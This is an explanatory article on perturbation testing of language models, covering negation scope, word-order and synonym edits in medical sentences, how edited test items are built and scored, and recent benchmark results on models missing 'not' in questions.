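# Negation, Word Order and Synonym Replacement as Tests of Whether Language Models Track Meaning

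## What a negation, a new word order or a replaced word does to meaning

Perturbation testing checks whether a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process or write language, responds to what a text means. The tester makes a small, deliberate change to a text, called a perturbation, runs the model on both versions, and checks whether the output changed when the meaning did, and only then. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals but does need to know what each edit does to the meaning, and working that out is often the harder part.

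Medical sentences make good test material because they are short and a missed "no" can change a patient's care. The table shows a few of them with a negation added, the words reordered or a word replaced.

| Original | Altered | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The scan shows a fracture. | The scan shows no fracture. | Changed |
| The infection followed the surgery. | The surgery followed the infection. | Changed |
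| The infection followed the surgery. | Surgery the infection the followed. | Destroyed |
| The nurse administered the drug. | It was the nurse who administered the drug. | Kept |
| The patient has shortness of breath. | The patient has dyspnea. | Kept |
| The patient has hypotension. | The patient has hypertension. | Changed |

The fracture sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one respect, so any difference in a model's output must come from that change. The infection and the surgery trade places around the verb, which is called a role swap. The words are the same, but the first version suggests that the infection was a complication of the operation, and the second suggests that the operation was done to treat the infection. A random shuffle of the same words has no definite meaning for a model to get right or wrong. If a model still gives its old answer after a shuffle,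 it has either used only the vocabulary or guessed the original order.

Reordering can also leave the meaning unchanged. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the nurse sentence alongside a passive version of a symptom report, "No chest pain or shortness of breath is reported by the patient". English uses word order to mark who did what, but it has other ways to mark this, and a writer who uses them can move the words around freely.

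Replacing a word has just as uneven an effect on meaning. "Dyspnea" is the medical term for shortness of breath, and Alkaeed uses that substitution as the standard example of an edit that shouldn't change a model's answer. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) look alike and appear in similar sentences, so a method that picks substitutes by similarity can easily confuse them. Alkaeed's procedure picks the candidate with the highest similarity score for each medical term. One of the examples given replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument), which is closely related but not a synonym.

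### Negation cues and their scope

A negation has a cue, the word or prefix that negates ("no", "not", "without", "denies", "un-"), and a scope, the part of the sentence that the cue applies to. In "no fever or cough", the scope of "no" covers both symptoms, so the patient has neither. In "no fever, but a cough", the scope ends at the comma, so the patient has a cough. The cue and the symptoms are the same in both, so a program that treats "cough" as negated whenever "no" comes before it will wrongly conclude that the second patient has no cough.

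In *The BioScope corpus* (2008), Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues had linguists mark cues and scopes by hand in a collection of more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports and biology papers. Some sentences had no single correct scope. "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics" may mean that nothing is impaired, or that something is impaired but not primarily. Context rarely settled such cases, so the linguists marked the wider scope by convention. They also found cues that don't negate anything. When a radiologist writes that a small amount of adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) "cannot be completely excluded", the adenopathy is still possible, and "not always" means "sometimes".

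The scope of a negation can also be much smaller than a clause. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people who "saw not one but three dolphins". They did see dolphins, because the "not" applies only to "one". The paper also contrasts "She didn't promise to help him" with "She promised not to help him". This difference matters in a clinic, where a doctor who didn't tell a patient to stop the tablets has given no instruction about stopping, while a doctor who told the patient not to stop them has given a firm one.

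Recognising the cue and working out its scope are therefore separate skills. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, treat both as the minimum for understanding a negated sentence. They gave two small models ten worked examples, then asked them to mark up new sentences. The better model copied out the scope correctly 76% of the time, but when asked for only the scope's last word, it was correct 33% of the time. Both tasks used the same sentences and scopes, so at least some of the difficulty comes from the form of the answer.

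Scope also explains why "no evidence of pneumonia" is weaker than "there is no pneumonia". In the first phrase, "no" applies to the evidence, so the phrase means that someone looked and found no sign of pneumonia. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, lists "no evidence of" among the wordings that make a report less certain. Farmer, Haas and colleagues (2024), in *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?*, note that "no fracture seen" is a weaker claim than "no fracture".

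Replacing "there is no pneumonia" with "no evidence of pneumonia" changes the meaning, although many readers would treat it as a matter of style. The second claim is weaker, and how much weaker depends on how well the test detects pneumonia. *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia* compared X-ray readings with the verdict of three physicians in 121 emergency patients who had respiratory symptoms. Among the patients whose X-ray the radiologist read as free of pneumonia, about 27% had it by the physicians' criteria. Nearly half of all the patients in the study had pneumonia, and the 27% would be lower in a group where it was less common. Still, *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients in which X-rays caught only 44% of the lung opacities visible on CT, a more detailed scan.

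### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference (NLI) gives testers a more exact way to describe how two sentences relate. The task is to label the relation between a first sentence, the premise, and a second, the hypothesis. Truong and colleagues define the three possible labels by whether, when the premise is true, the hypothesis must also be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

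Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, built a medical dataset on this plan. They showed clinicians a line from a patient's history and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used this example:

- Premise: "Patient has type II diabetes."
- Entailment: "Patient suffers from a chronic condition."
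- Neutral: "Patient has hypertension."
- Contradiction: "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications."

These judgments depend on medical knowledge, and "must be true" is less strict in practice than in formal logic. When two radiologists labelled each other's pairs in a pilot, they disagreed mostly over "definitely true" versus "maybe true". One would have the usual case in mind while the other thought of an exception, such as a patient who was lying. For the same reason, the contradiction label in NLI also covers sentences that almost certainly cannot both be true of the same situation.

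The definitions of the labels determine how negating a hypothesis changes its label. If the premise entails a hypothesis, it contradicts the negation, so "Patient does not suffer from a chronic condition" contradicts the diabetes premise. If a hypothesis is neutral, the premise leaves open whether it is true, so its negation, such as "Patient does not have hypertension", is also neutral. If the premise contradicts a hypothesis, it entails the negation.

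This neat pattern depends on where the "not" goes. It has to sit in the hypothesis, and its scope has to cover the whole claim. Negate the premise instead, and "Patient does not have type II diabetes" leaves it open whether the patient suffers from a chronic condition, because there are plenty of others. Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, give an idea of how the labels shift in ordinary, non-medical text. They examined English pairs in which another team had added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both:

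| Label before adding "not" | Becomes entailment | Becomes neutral | Becomes contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 26% | 7.5% | 66% |
| Neutral | 3% | 83% | 14% |
| Contradiction | 40% | 43% | 17% |

After negation, the entailed and neutral pairs mostly have the labels that the definitions predict. The contradictory pairs end up with a mix of labels, probably in large part because many of the negations were added to the premise. A tester who inserts "not" and flips the label automatically will mislabel a good share of the test, so a person has to read the new pairs.

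NLI also gives a usable definition of "same meaning". Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, count two wordings of a medical question as equivalent only if each entails the other. "The patient has dyspnea" and "the patient has shortness of breath" meet this test. Replacing "type II diabetes" with "a chronic condition" fails it, because the original entails the new wording but not the reverse, and the edit loses the name of the disease.

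### The models under test

Researchers run perturbation tests on three rather different kinds of system. All of them take in text as tokens, words or pieces of words that the model converts into lists of numbers. Most rely mainly on attention, which updates each token's numbers by mixing in those of other tokens, in proportions that the model computes for each text. Through attention, a "no" can affect how the model treats "fracture" a few words later.

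An NLI classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis together and returns a probability for each of three labels. Engineers usually make one by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on thousands of labelled pairs.

A sentence-embedding model turns each sentence into a single list of numbers, its embedding. Programs compare two sentences by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a score of at most 1 that measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Search engines and record-matching tools rely on such scores. No particular score indicates that two sentences contradict each other, and Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can be scored as highly similar.

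A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts the next token over and over. At each step it gives every candidate token a raw score, the logit, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A tester can get a model's answer from its next-token probabilities without generating any text. Alkaeed and colleagues end each multiple-choice question with "Answer:" and take the most probable next token among the letters A to E as the model's answer. Repeating the run gives the same result, so a changed answer can't be due to random sampling.

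### Two opposite failures

A model can go wrong by ignoring an edit that changes the meaning of a text or by reacting to one that doesn't. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) calls the first kind of model overly stable and the second overly sensitive. For example, an overly stable model gives the same answer for "shows a fracture" and "shows no fracture", while an overly sensitive one changes its diagnosis when "shortness of breath" becomes "dyspnea".

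Their own experiment tested for overstability indirectly. They left the question alone and added a sentence to the end of the passage that resembled an answer without being one. Asked about a quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system switched from the right name to that of a man who, according to the added sentence, had played in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The system's underlying mistake was to treat two different games as the same one, which is overstability. But because its answer changed when the correct answer hadn't, the mistake looks like oversensitivity. A tester who checks only whether an answer changed can therefore mistake one failure for the other.

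Both failures also appear in models newer than those of 2017. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave leading models of the time 50 programming problems and changed a single quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") in each, which changed the task. Only 54% of the generated programs reflected the change. In the opposite direction, *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for generating harmless edits, documents cases where a slip that any user might make in a science question turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, even though a separate model had judged the two versions equivalent. Average accuracy can hide such cases, presumably because other answers flip from wrong to right. Negation also makes this oversensitivity worse. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, rewordings that switched between asking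 about presence and asking about absence while keeping the meaning flipped 25–35% of answers, more than any other kind of rewording.

Either failure would be easy to fix alone. A program that answers "no fracture" to everything gives the same answer however the text is reworded, but it is useless. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a less obvious version of this problem in image classifiers. Defences that made the classifiers less sensitive to meaningless changes also made them worse at noticing meaningful ones. Some classifiers were mathematically guaranteed not to change their output for any change below a certain size, but some changes below that size turned the image into something else to human eyes.

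## How a perturbation test is built and scored

A perturbation test needs texts with known correct answers, a checked correct answer for each edited version, and a way to score the model's outputs on both versions together. For example, the premise "The scan shows a fracture of the left wrist" entails the hypothesis "The patient has a broken bone". Adding "not" changes the hypothesis to "The patient does not have a broken bone", which the premise contradicts. A model passes only if it labels both pairs correctly.

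Software can do most of the work of building and scoring a perturbation test, but if the tester records the wrong answer for an altered item, a model that answers it correctly loses points.

### Choosing and editing the texts

Most testers start from an existing test set. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a public competition in which models read part of a breast cancer trial report and decided whether it entailed or contradicted a statement. The organisers turned 500 test statements into 5,000 edited ones: paraphrases, contradictory rewrites, statements with changed numbers, and statements with an irrelevant medical definition added. They kept the edits secret until testing closed to prevent training on them, but several teams trained on similar edits they had made themselves.

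In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's creators edit it by hand, since they know best what it should test. For many common datasets, about a person-week of work produced roughly 1,000 edited items. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because this would bias the test towards that model's quirks.

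Rules can make perturbed sentences faster to produce. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) wrote rules that find the main verb of a sentence and negate it, so that "I went to the store" becomes "I did not go to the store". They inspected 100 results and found 96 correct. That is a good rate, but the rules covered only easy cases, excluding questions and sentences with more than one negation.

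A rule can also produce a grammatical question whose meaning differs slightly from the one intended. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". "What is not the capital of India?" works as intended, but "What is never the capital of India?" seems to cover all of history. They screened 126,756 negated questions and threw out 17%, nearly all because the negation did not exactly reverse the original question. "Never" accounted for 84% of those.

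Negating a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots to fill, can also produce a leading question. "Is it not probable that the patient has pneumonia?" seems to expect a yes. To avoid this, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses matched openings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

The last option is to have a language model make the edits. Rezaei and Blanco tried this with Llama 2 and GPT-4, both from 2023, but the models kept making extra changes that restored the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training for truthfulness made the models less likely to write false versions of Wikipedia sentences. Alkaeed and colleagues, who needed harmless rewordings of medical questions, gave GPT-4o-mini a list of things not to change, including negation, dosages and the side of the body.

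Gardner and colleagues expected harmless edits to be easier to automate than edits that change the label, because automating the latter usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". A small audit in *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Human checkers accepted 42 of 48 edits that a language model had made to corrupt a text, but only 36 of 50 that it had made as harmless paraphrases (43 under a looser standard). That may be because far more edits corrupt a text than preserve its meaning exactly.

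### Why the label is the weak step

Much of the evidence on bad labels comes from synonym attacks, which replace words in a text with similar ones until a classifier's output changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews. They showed crowd workers each text before and after the attack and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output switched from positive to negative, which seems reasonable because the edit had made the review negative.

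Morris and colleagues report only average ratings, not how many edits changed the meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues nevertheless cite them for the claim that 38% of automatic edits altered the meaning, and elsewhere in the same paper for a figure of 10–15%. In the original paper, 38% is the share of edits that introduced grammatical errors.

Attacks also tend to select bad edits, because the search stops when the classifier's answer changes, and an edit that changes the meaning is likely to change the answer. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits and added a grammar checker, which raised the average rating to about 4. TextFooler's success rate on one set of film reviews then fell from 85% to 14%.

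Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96–99% of successful attacks by four methods failed to preserve meaning. They based the estimate on crowd workers' judgments of single replaced words. Even for the best method, only 24% of replacements, shown in context, reached "somewhat agree". An attack is valid only if every replacement in it is valid, so the probabilities multiply. With three replacements, 0.24³ leaves about 1%. The result depends heavily on that strict standard for each word. It also treats the replacements as independent, although Hauser and colleagues argue that this, if anything, overstates the share of valid attacks.

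High rejection rates also need careful interpretation, because examples can be rejected for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of test items altered to fool models, discarded more than 85% of what most attack methods produced, but it dropped around 60–80% of examples because the edits didn't fool other models.

Many tests require only that the edited text keep its correct label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people read original and attacked texts, and they gave the expected label to 89% of the originals and 72% of the attacked versions. A film review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive, but changing "left" to "right" in a medical sentence can make it false.

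People can check the perturbed questions, but they don't always agree. Three members of Yoon and colleagues' team judged 240 negated questions, and all three agreed on whether the negation reversed the whole question only 77% of the time. The team used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge the full set. It matched the human majority on that criterion 85% of the time, but was too strict about "never".

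GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the models tested. It changed its answer on only 48% of the negated questions whose originals it had got right, so a model that often ignores "not" was deciding which uses of "not" were sound. The same model also scored the answers, which seems less worrying to me because deciding whether two answers both name Madrid doesn't require understanding the negation, and its scores agreed very closely with people's. Models that judge paraphrases have a more mixed record. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings agreed substantially with human ratings on one measure (a weighted kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on another (a rank correlation of 0.45).

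### Entailment in both directions

The rule that two wordings are equivalent only if each entails the other can also filter edits automatically, and it is stricter than a similarity score. Alkaeed and colleagues apply it with NLI models. Write $p$ for the original question, $p'$ for the reworded one, and $e$ and $c$ for the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. A rewording passes if

$$e(p \to p') \ge 0.85, \quad e(p' \to p) \ge 0.85,$$

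and if $c$ stays below a set limit in both directions.

Three NLI models checked each rewording, which was kept if at least two passed it. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed this filter, and 1,761 remained after two language-model judges and a clinician reviewed them. This suggests the filter let through few bad rewordings, though that rests on one clinician's judgment. The clinician didn't review the 224 rewordings the filter rejected, so it's unknown how many of those were acceptable.

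The check is also circular if the NLI model has the weakness the test is meant to detect. For example, an NLI model that ignores "denies" would classify "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as entailing each other. The pair would then enter the test as a harmless rewording, and the test would mark a medical model as unstable for correctly distinguishing the two sentences.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) sums up earlier tests as showing that NLI models often fail to generalise across contrasts in negation and scope. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), an NLI model gave a high entailment score to the incomplete sentence "Bar is at", apparently because its words overlapped with the premise.

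Using several checkers helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. All three of Alkaeed and colleagues' models have "MNLI" in their names, after a general NLI dataset, so they probably miss some of the same ones. That study's ban on changing negation and its clinician's review give some protection, but a test that relies on the NLI filter alone has neither. An easy precaution is to plant pairs with known answers, which Morris and colleagues suggest for catching careless human raters. This should work just as well on an NLI model, which can be tested on a few dozen pairs that differ by a "not" to see how many it lets through.

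### Running the model and scoring the pair

The tester runs the model on each version separately and keeps the rest of the prompt identical. A model that saw both versions at once could spot the difference by comparing them, but in clinical use it would have only one version of a patient's record. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, follow this rule with pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, with an error in only one note of each pair.

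For the scores, write $s_i$ for the original text in pair $i$, $s_i'$ for the edited one, $L$ for the correct label and $f$ for the model's answer. The brackets equal 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. With $N$ pairs, the accuracy on each member is

$$A_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[f(s_i)=L(s_i)], \qquad A_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[f(s_i')=L(s_i')].$$

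The both-correct rate counts only pairs in which the model gets both members right:

$$\text{BCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[f(s_i)=L(s_i) \text{ and } f(s_i')=L(s_i')].$$

Gardner and colleagues apply the same idea to larger sets of edits, where one mistake fails the whole set. This can lower a score a lot. Rezaei and Blanco cite results for CondaQA, a question-answering test in which each passage has three edited versions. One older model answered 73% of the questions correctly, but it answered a question correctly for the original passage and all three edits only 42% of the time.

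Neither measure suits a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?", which has countless correct answers. For these, Yoon and colleagues use the answer-change rate, the share of originally correct answers that change under negation:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\sum_i [f(s_i)=L(s_i) \text{ and } f(s_i') \ne f(s_i)]}{\sum_i [f(s_i)=L(s_i)]}.$$

Here "$\ne$" means different in meaning, so a new spelling of Madrid doesn't count as a change. A changed answer can still be a bad one, such as "blue", so the researchers also record whether the new answer is the right kind of thing.

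The clinical-trial task has only two labels, which can be coded as 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. Jullien and colleagues define

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_i |f(s_i) - f(s_i')|$$

over the $N_F$ pairs where $L(s_i') \ne L(s_i)$ and $f(s_i) = L(s_i)$, and

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_i \left(1 - |f(s_i) - f(s_i')|\right)$$

over the $N_C$ pairs where $L(s_i') = L(s_i)$.

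Faithfulness counts only the originals that the model got right, so a model could get ten out of 100 right, change all ten answers after the edit and score 100%. Consistency also includes the originals that the model got wrong, so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the edit is scored as consistent. Consistency selects pairs by label rather than meaning, so it includes pairs in which a contradicted statement was rewritten into a different contradicted statement.

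Faithfulness is also a weak measure in this task because the contradictory rewrites all have the label "contradiction", so a model that gives that answer whenever the wording looks unfamiliar will score well. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own entry, whose more "faithful" version was less accurate on unedited statements. A model that overuses "contradiction" would do badly on paraphrases of entailed statements, so the two scores need to be read together.

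### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 pairs like the wrist fracture example, each with an entailed original and a contradictory edit. The table shows how five models would score. The accuracy column covers all 200 texts.

| Model | Originals right | Edits right | Accuracy | Both-correct rate | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
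| Guesses at random (on average) | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% right, errors in different pairs | 80 | 80 | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% right, errors unrelated (on average) | 80 | 80 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 80% right, errors in the same pairs | 80 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The model that always answers "entailment" has the same accuracy as random guessing but never gets a pair right. The last three models have identical accuracy, and their both-correct rates differ because of where the errors fall. If the 20 wrong originals and the 20 wrong edits belong to different pairs, they spoil 40 pairs and leave 60. If they fall in the same pairs, they spoil only 20. In general,

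$$\max(0,\; A_{\text{orig}} + A_{\text{edit}} - 1) \;\le\; \text{BCR} \;\le\; \min(A_{\text{orig}}, A_{\text{edit}}).$$

When there are only two labels and the correct label changes in every pair, Faithfulness is the both-correct rate divided by $A_{\text{orig}}$, and it equals the answer-change rate.

Zhang and Beheshti show that F1, a standard score in medical text processing, can hide a useless model completely. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged notes that really contain an error) with recall (the share of errors that the model flags). A model that flags every note in a balanced set of pairs has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

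$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

That looks moderate, but the model hasn't distinguished the two items in any pair. Most of the 15 models tested did worse on pairs than random guessing would.

### What a failed pair shows

If the labels are right, a failed pair shows that the model gave at least one wrong output, but not why. A model that marks "The patient does not have a broken bone" as entailed may have missed the "not", or it may answer "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis share a topic.

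In the third row of the table, the model gives the same answer to both versions in 40 pairs, as if the "not" weren't there. In the last row, it never does that, but it gets 20 pairs backwards, calling the original a contradiction and the negated version an entailment. Those errors look more like a missing fact, such as not knowing that a fracture is a broken bone, than a missed "not".

Additional edits can help identify why a model fails. The crowd workers who built CondaQA edited each negated statement in three ways. They paraphrased it, changed the scope of its negation, and removed the negation. A model that handles the paraphrase and the removal but fails when the scope changes probably has trouble with scope. Zhang and Beheshti instead asked models to cite the evidence for each verdict. The models often cited the relevant sentence in both notes but still misjudged both. This suggests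 that they had trouble judging the sentence rather than finding it, though the evidence a model cites may not be what produced its verdict.

Gardner and colleagues note that perturbation tests can reveal a failure but can't confirm an ability, because nobody can write every possible edit. A model that handles "no fracture" may still misread "fracture excluded".

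## How often models miss a "not" in questions and instructions

In 2020, Allyson Ettinger gave BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, the sentence "A robin is not a ...", and BERT still suggested "bird". Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found the same error in several models that year. Bigger models did no better at first. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) used prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ..." and measured how much weight a model's top guesses gave to wrong words such as "painkiller". In one family of models, the smallest, with 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did best. The error score was 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, was much better than GPT-3 at telling synonyms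 from antonyms (69% correct against 50%) and improved on most other classification tests, but it did slightly worse on the ibuprofen-style sentences, with an error score of 0.195.

### Repeating the answer to the original question

The most direct recent evidence is the October 2026 benchmark by Yoon and colleagues. They took questions from six existing test sets (two on general facts, two on reasoning about invented people and places, and two on images), negated each in four ways, and kept 105,048 pairs after screening. A model failed a pair if it answered the original question correctly but gave the same answer to the negated version when asked it separately.

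The table shows results for the half of the pairs that they reserved for testing.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Correct answers repeated after negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
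| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5 repeated about two in five of its correct answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna repeated just over half. Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, did slightly better than either. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, whereas size did not help in the 2023 tests. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of answer, such as another city in place of Madrid.

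Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text sources. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 58% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 45%. The averages weight every source equally, although SynthWorlds, one of the invented-world sets, supplied only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. Both closed models did worst on SynthWorlds, and without it Claude Sonnet 5's overall rate would fall from 40% to 35% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 52% to 49%.

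OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models by December 2026, and no comparable paired test of those seems to have appeared yet.

The failures were more common when a model was more confident. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence in the six open models by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, and the models were most likely to repeat their highest-confidence answers when the question was negated. The strength of this link varied by model. The paper's analysis of the models' internals suggests that "not" has an effect, but one too weak to displace a well-supported answer. If this holds in medicine, models would have the most trouble excluding the best-known drug for a condition.

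Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what isn't the capital of a country will do well on Spain and badly on France. Yoon and colleagues found that negating a question changed the answer less often when the original answer was the model's favourite, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and source. For Gemma 3 12B, answers changed 34% of the time when the original was the favourite and 53% when it wasn't. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the researchers identified the favourite from the answers to negated questions, and a frequently repeated answer is more likely to end up as the favourite.

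### Whether the questions are fair

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange thing to ask. A person might well assume a typing error and answer "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were clear. Their automatic judge failed only 1% of the constructed questions for grammar and 5% for ambiguity, and the three team members who read a sample agreed on both points about 99% of the time. But the judge had instructions not to fail a question for being unusual in ordinary conversation, so the checks establish that the questions have a clear literal meaning, under which "Madrid" is wrong, but not that a reader would take them literally. The link with confidence doesn't settle whether models miss the "not" either, because a model that is surer of the fact may also have more reason to suspect a typing error.

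A question with "not" in it is a little more natural when it comes with a passage to read. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, gave models a text that mentions Jimi Hendrix and several other people, then asked who did not set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival. Mistral 7B answered "Jimi Hendrix", the same answer it gave when asked who did. They also built a multiple-choice version with Hendrix among four names, so a model fails only by picking him.

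Kim and colleagues' failure rate isn't comparable with the one in the table because they divide repeated correct answers by all questions, not just those the model first got right. A model that answers 40% of the original questions correctly and repeats half of those answers has a failure rate of 20% by their measure and 50% by Yoon and colleagues'. A model can therefore seem to miss negation less often by Kim and colleagues' measure because it knows less.

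*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a system that answers medical exam questions using the internal representations of an existing language model. With Qwen3 8B as that model, the system correctly answered 34.9% of the questions containing "except", "not", "false", "incorrect" or "least", compared with 48.7% of the rest. Every version the researchers trained did worse on the questions containing these words, by 5 to 14 percentage points. They suggest that a question about what isn't true has a representation close to its topic, so the system may pick a true option as the best match, but they didn't test this.

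The objection that the questions are odd applies less to this result than to the Madrid questions. But this result is weaker evidence about negation itself, because the exam questions don't come in pairs and those with "except" may be harder for other reasons. For instance, a candidate has to recognise several true statements to find the false one.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can affect a model's accuracy as much as its presence does. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on short yes-or-no problems. For example, one problem gives the premise "Savir must be at the party" and asks whether it is probable that he will be there. The researchers negated the same questions in two ways, with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?", "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?") and with a separate word ("Is it not correct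 that ...?", "Is it not valid to conclude that ...?"). Across the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The table gives some of the largest gaps and one case where accuracy was higher with "not".

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
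| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 17.5% means that it usually gave the opposite of the answer marked correct. It would do this if it ignored the "not", but also if it took the question as a request for agreement, so that "yes" meant that he will be there. Both explanations predict the same answers, so these questions can't show which is right. "Is it not safe to stop the tablets?" is ambiguous in the same way, and a bare "yes" from a person or a model could be dangerous.

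Ambiguity may not fully explain the results. "Is it not probable that ...?" also sounds like a request for agreement, but models scored 56.5% on it, about as well as on the prefix forms.

The question "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" invites a "yes", so Kim and colleagues negate the answer instead of the verb. They ask whether "not Beijing", meaning some other city, is the capital of China.

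Comparing the prefix questions with their affirmative versions gives a cleaner estimate of how much negation lowers accuracy, because the prefix questions are unambiguous. Accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points, from 71.0% to 58.4% when "true" became "false", from 69.9% to 56.0% when "correct" became "incorrect", and from 67.6% to 48.8% when "valid" became "invalid". But some models lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. The researchers scored each model separately on questions where "yes" was right and where "no" was right, and only nine of the 29 got more than half right on both. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the results describe immediate answers.

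### Finding the cue and its scope

A model can miss a "not" by overlooking it or by misjudging which part of the sentence it negates. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested two small models on both skills: GPT-J 6B, from 2021, and the more recent Qwen3 4B. The test sentences came from reviews and contained "not", "no" or "n't". When asked to copy out the negation, GPT-J was right 62.0% of the time and Qwen3 64.3%. A simple baseline that required no understanding of the sentence got 64.7%.

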